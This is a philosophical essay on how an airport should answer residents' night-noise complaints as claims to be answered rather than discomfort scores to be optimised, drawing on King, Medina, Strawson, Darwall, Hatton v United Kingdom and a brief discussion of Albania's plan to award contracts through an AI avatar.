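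A sleep survey uses residents as sources with their consent, which is not insulting. The problem arises when the airport won't accept that anything a resident says could tell it something it didn't know. *Prediscursive Epistemic Injury* (Lobb, 2018) describes a doctor who makes a show of consulting his patient, then doubts her as soon as she contradicts his paperwork. An airport would be doing the same if it invited comments and then rejected every report of a landing at 23:20 because its log showed 22:58. The log may be right, but the airport can show it to residents and let them challenge it.

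Some people protest by making the data about them unreliable. Milan (2024), in *Resistance in the data-driven society*, mentions Go Rando, a browser extension that hides people's feelings from Facebook by adding noise to the profile it builds of them, and shoppers who swap loyalty cards to muddle a supermarket's records. An analyst who managed to filter out the noise would improve the forecasts but also remove the protest from the data.

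Fricker was mainly concerned with prejudice, and philosophers disagree about whether someone can suffer this kind of harm without it. But even an unprejudiced airport could believe everything the resident wrote, record that it had promised no flights after eleven and that one had landed at 23:20, and do nothing else. That would be enough for an informant, who wants to be believed, but the resident also wants a reply.

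### Peace and quiet

In 1963 eight clergymen criticised civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, as unwise and untimely. King (1963) replied in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* with a history of the dispute, including a promise the city's merchants had broken. The previous September, they had promised to take down humiliating racial signs in their shops, and civil rights leaders had agreed to stop all demonstrations in return, but months later the signs were still up.

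Counting demonstrations would have suggested that Birmingham was improving during the months when protests were suspended. King called this sort of calm "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" and contrasted it with a positive peace, which requires justice. The city had refused to negotiate in good faith, and the protesters wanted to create enough tension to force it to do so. If the objective were to minimise tension, jailing the protesters and removing the stores' racial signs would be two ways to achieve it.

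*Political Tension* (Heim 2020) develops King's remarks into a general theory, in which tension is a felt demand to resolve a disagreement about how a political arrangement works. Heim argues that tension carries information about faults that would otherwise stay hidden, and that societies that suppress it for too long risk an explosion. They should therefore care less about stability and more about being able to change smoothly. Like Lorentzen's model, this gives even a selfish government a reason to pay attention. But the signs in Birmingham would have been wrong even if they had never led to a demonstration, and a government that listened only to avoid explosions would then have had no reason to remove them.

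People can also silence a protest without disputing its claims. José Medina, in a chapter of *Protest and Dissent*, edited by Schwartzberg (2020), discusses American athletes whose critics tell them to keep politics out of sport. After Tommie Smith and John Carlos raised their fists at a medal ceremony in 1968, the US Olympic Committee suspended them and sent them home. Yet sports events are full of flags and anthems, so a rule against politics tends to exclude only dissent. Medina is right about this inconsistency, but he also argues that imposing silence about serious injustice would be taking a side even in a stadium with no political symbols. That is harder to accept as a general rule, because spectators have some interest in an afternoon without an argument, though it is a small one compared with the police killings that many recent protests were about.

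An airport can silence people through the design of its complaints form, without forbidding them to say anything. Suppose a resident wants to accuse the airport of breaking a promise, but the form only has boxes for the time, the loudness and the postcode. Her accusation will enter the database as "noise, 23:20", and the modeller who receives the data will never know that she made one. Medina's *The Epistemology of Protest* (2023) examines the obligations of citizens and institutions to give protests proper uptake, which means responding to them as protests. The airport cannot respond to hers in this way because its form leaves out the accusation.

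### A planner can't talk to everyone

Strawson allowed that we can take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, as a rest from "the strains of involvement" or as a help in making policy. A planner choosing a site for a runway that will open in twenty years can't discuss it with everyone who will live nearby, because some of them haven't been born. A discomfort score also protects people who can't accuse anyone, such as a baby who wakes whenever an aircraft passes.

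King admitted to the same practical problem. He told the clergymen that he seldom answered criticism, because answering all of it would leave his secretaries time for little else. He answered the clergymen because he thought their criticism was sincere.

Answering every complaint may take less work than it seems. At half an hour each, replying to all 26,390 complaints and inquiries that the US Federal Aviation Administration received in 2025 would take about 13,200 hours, or a year's work for roughly eight full-time staff. Claims are also easier to combine than discomforts, which vary from house to house. If the airport made its promise to the whole town, it needs to establish only once whether it broke that promise, and one public answer can deal with a thousand letters about it. The airport needs to hear separately only from people whose circumstances differ, such as a man with a personal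 assurance from the airport's manager.

A planner can therefore take the detached view while she builds the model, and no model of night flights could include every promise ever made. But she would be wrong to treat a letter as useless because she can't include it in the model.

### Counting the value of an answer

A consequentialist, who judges actions by how good their results are, can count being answered as a good result. People like it and it builds trust, so the airport should include it in the objective. Suppose a proper reply, in which an official looks up the promise and explains the late flight, takes 2 units of staff time and makes the resident feel 3 units better. A warm standard letter takes 0.1 units and makes her feel 2.5 units better. The standard letter has a net value of 2.4, against 1 for the proper reply, so the airport sends it even if her accusation is true.

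A more careful consequentialist would give credit only for real answers and none for the standard letter, so the proper reply would score highest. But somebody would still have to decide which replies are real answers by comparing them with the promise and the landing times, and the value of 3 units doesn't help with that. The airport would also stop answering whenever a reply cost more than 3 units. Because the most complicated cases take longest to investigate, people with complicated grievances would be the least likely to get an answer.

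The best version of the reply holds that officials should answer accusations on their merits, rather than do a calculation for each letter, because institutions that work this way make fewer mistakes and treat people better in the long run. Strawson thought that usefulness in controlling behaviour was the wrong sort of basis for blame and punishment as we understand them. But McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's own position as consequentialist, so the two views may conflict less than they seem to.

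Darwall doesn't rule out consequentialism either, provided it starts from some assumption about people's authority to make demands on one another. In a footnote he suggests that utilitarians who want to satisfy preferences are best understood as honouring everyone's equal claims. This is an attractive way to think about the airport's model. Each outlying household's 0.05 would be in the objective because the household has a right to have its discomfort counted, and a modeller who left it out would wrong the residents. But then the residents are also entitled to ask why the figure is 0.05, and somebody has to be able to tell them.

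So a consequentialist can keep everything that matters about the resident's letter, as long as the people who reply to her care whether she is right. The resident is worse off if they decide each time whether a reply would serve the objective.

### Protests that are mistaken, tactical or hostile

Many protesters are wrong about the facts. This isn't much of a problem for the view that protests are claims, since a protest can be mistaken only if it claims something. The right answer to a false accusation is to say that it's false and give the evidence. Medina accepts that protesters sometimes react to evils that don't exist, but asks their critics to look into the alleged wrong before worrying about the disruption.

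Protests can also be tactical. The organisers in Birmingham planned their campaign for Easter, the busiest shopping season after Christmas, because a boycott would then put the most pressure on the merchants. They later postponed it until after a mayoral run-off, so that nobody could use it to cloud the issues. This planning didn't make King's accusation about the signs any less true. Elsewhere in Schwartzberg's volume, Richard Thompson Ford complains that many recent protests mainly gratify the people who take part, and that powerful groups use them to gain further benefits. If he's right, officials have a reason to give less weight to the size of a crowd, but they still have to find out whether its accusation is true.

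The hardest protests to deal with are those that aim to take away other people's rights. Suppose refugees move into an empty airport hotel and gain 50 units, while neighbours who dislike foreigners suffer 60 units of discomfort. If a model counts all discomfort, closing the hotel gives the higher total. An official who treats the neighbours' protest as a claim will ask what entitles them to demand the closure. If their only ground is where the refugees come from, she can refuse and explain why without weighing their 60 units. A modeller can get the same result by excluding hostile discomfort from the total, but must first make the same judgement as the official. Hostile protest therefore counts more against adding up discomfort than against listening to claims.

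Standards also apply to how people press their claims. In *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Edmund Tweedy Flanigan argues that protest is a way of saying "no" to a wrong and can be worthwhile even when it changes nothing. The members of the White Rose group, for example, distributed pamphlets against the Nazis in Munich in 1942 and died for it without bringing down the regime. On this view, a protest should target the people responsible and be forceful enough for the wrong without being excessive. Blocking a hospital's entrance over one late flight would target the wrong people and be excessive.

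Flanigan concludes that extreme wrongs can justify violence with no hope of success, as in the Warsaw ghetto in 1943. That seems right when people are fighting those who have come to kill them, as they were in Warsaw. It is less clear what the standards imply when a forceful protest would hurt bystanders. Protesters who judge their own case may well overestimate the wrong, and the airport is biased towards underestimating it, so neither side should make the final judgement.

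### Keeping a claim open

The airport needs a way to deal with claims alongside its model, and the simplest is a duty to give reasons. Someone with access to the old promises and the landing times reads the resident's letter and responds to the claims in it. The airport could also keep a list of open claims that records what people allege, who has to answer them, and whether they have received a remedy, a refusal with reasons or no answer yet. It shouldn't give staff a target for shortening the list, or they may close claims the way Chinese officials deleted petitions.

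She also needs to be able to appeal to someone whom the airport can't dismiss and who can order it to act. Some residents disagree with the objective itself, like those who thought the British government's aim for night noise should put local people's health first. They need a hearing before anyone runs the solver, from people with the power to change the objective, because an appeal body that can only check the arithmetic can't help them.

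Automation makes all of this harder. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), the law professor Michael Livermore discusses Albania's plan to let an artificial intelligence avatar award all government supply contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore worries that an automated system leaves nobody to persuade. Adding staff who click "approve" all day wouldn't help, because people are protected by an institution whose members argue, object and sometimes refuse. He concedes that Albania may have a good case for the plan, given its problems with corruption.

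That concession matters because officials can also disobey for bad purposes. The police who took bribes to keep petitioners off the register in Beijing were resisting the central government's wishes. Livermore's essay argues from political principles and gives no evidence on how often official resistance helps the public. It makes a good case for having a person who can say no, as long as that person is accountable to someone.

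### What procedures changed at Heathrow

Residents and councils near Heathrow spent ten years testing such procedures in court. In 1993 the government introduced a scheme that limited the combined noise score of night flights rather than the number of flights. Local councils challenged it. A judge ruled that the law required a limit on the number, and the government added one.

In 1995 another judge found a consultation paper misleading because it didn't make clear that the new policy would allow more noise at Heathrow than in 1988. The government published the missing information, considered the responses and kept the policy, so the councils' win in court didn't change the aircraft noise that residents heard.

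Eight residents then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In its final judgment in *Hatton v United Kingdom* (2003), the court decided by twelve votes to five that the night flights didn't violate their right to respect for their homes and private lives. But it held, by sixteen votes to one, that Britain had failed to give them an effective remedy. At the time, English courts could consider whether the policy was unlawful or irrational, but not whether the increase in night flights, the residents' main complaint, was justified.

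Appeals seem to make more difference when they concern one person and a clear set of rules. British tribunals have for years overturned more than half of the decisions on personal independence payment, a disability benefit, that reach a hearing. Many people therefore got a different result because a tribunal had to hear their case. People with strong cases are probably more likely to persist that far, so these figures don't show that more than half of all decisions were wrong.

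It is harder to tell whether protest changes a policy. The British government kept the night limits at Stansted after communities opposed their removal, but it might have kept them anyway. An airport could make this easier to judge by publishing what it changed after each claim it upheld. For the 1995 consultation paper, such a record would have shown that the information was corrected but the policy did not change.
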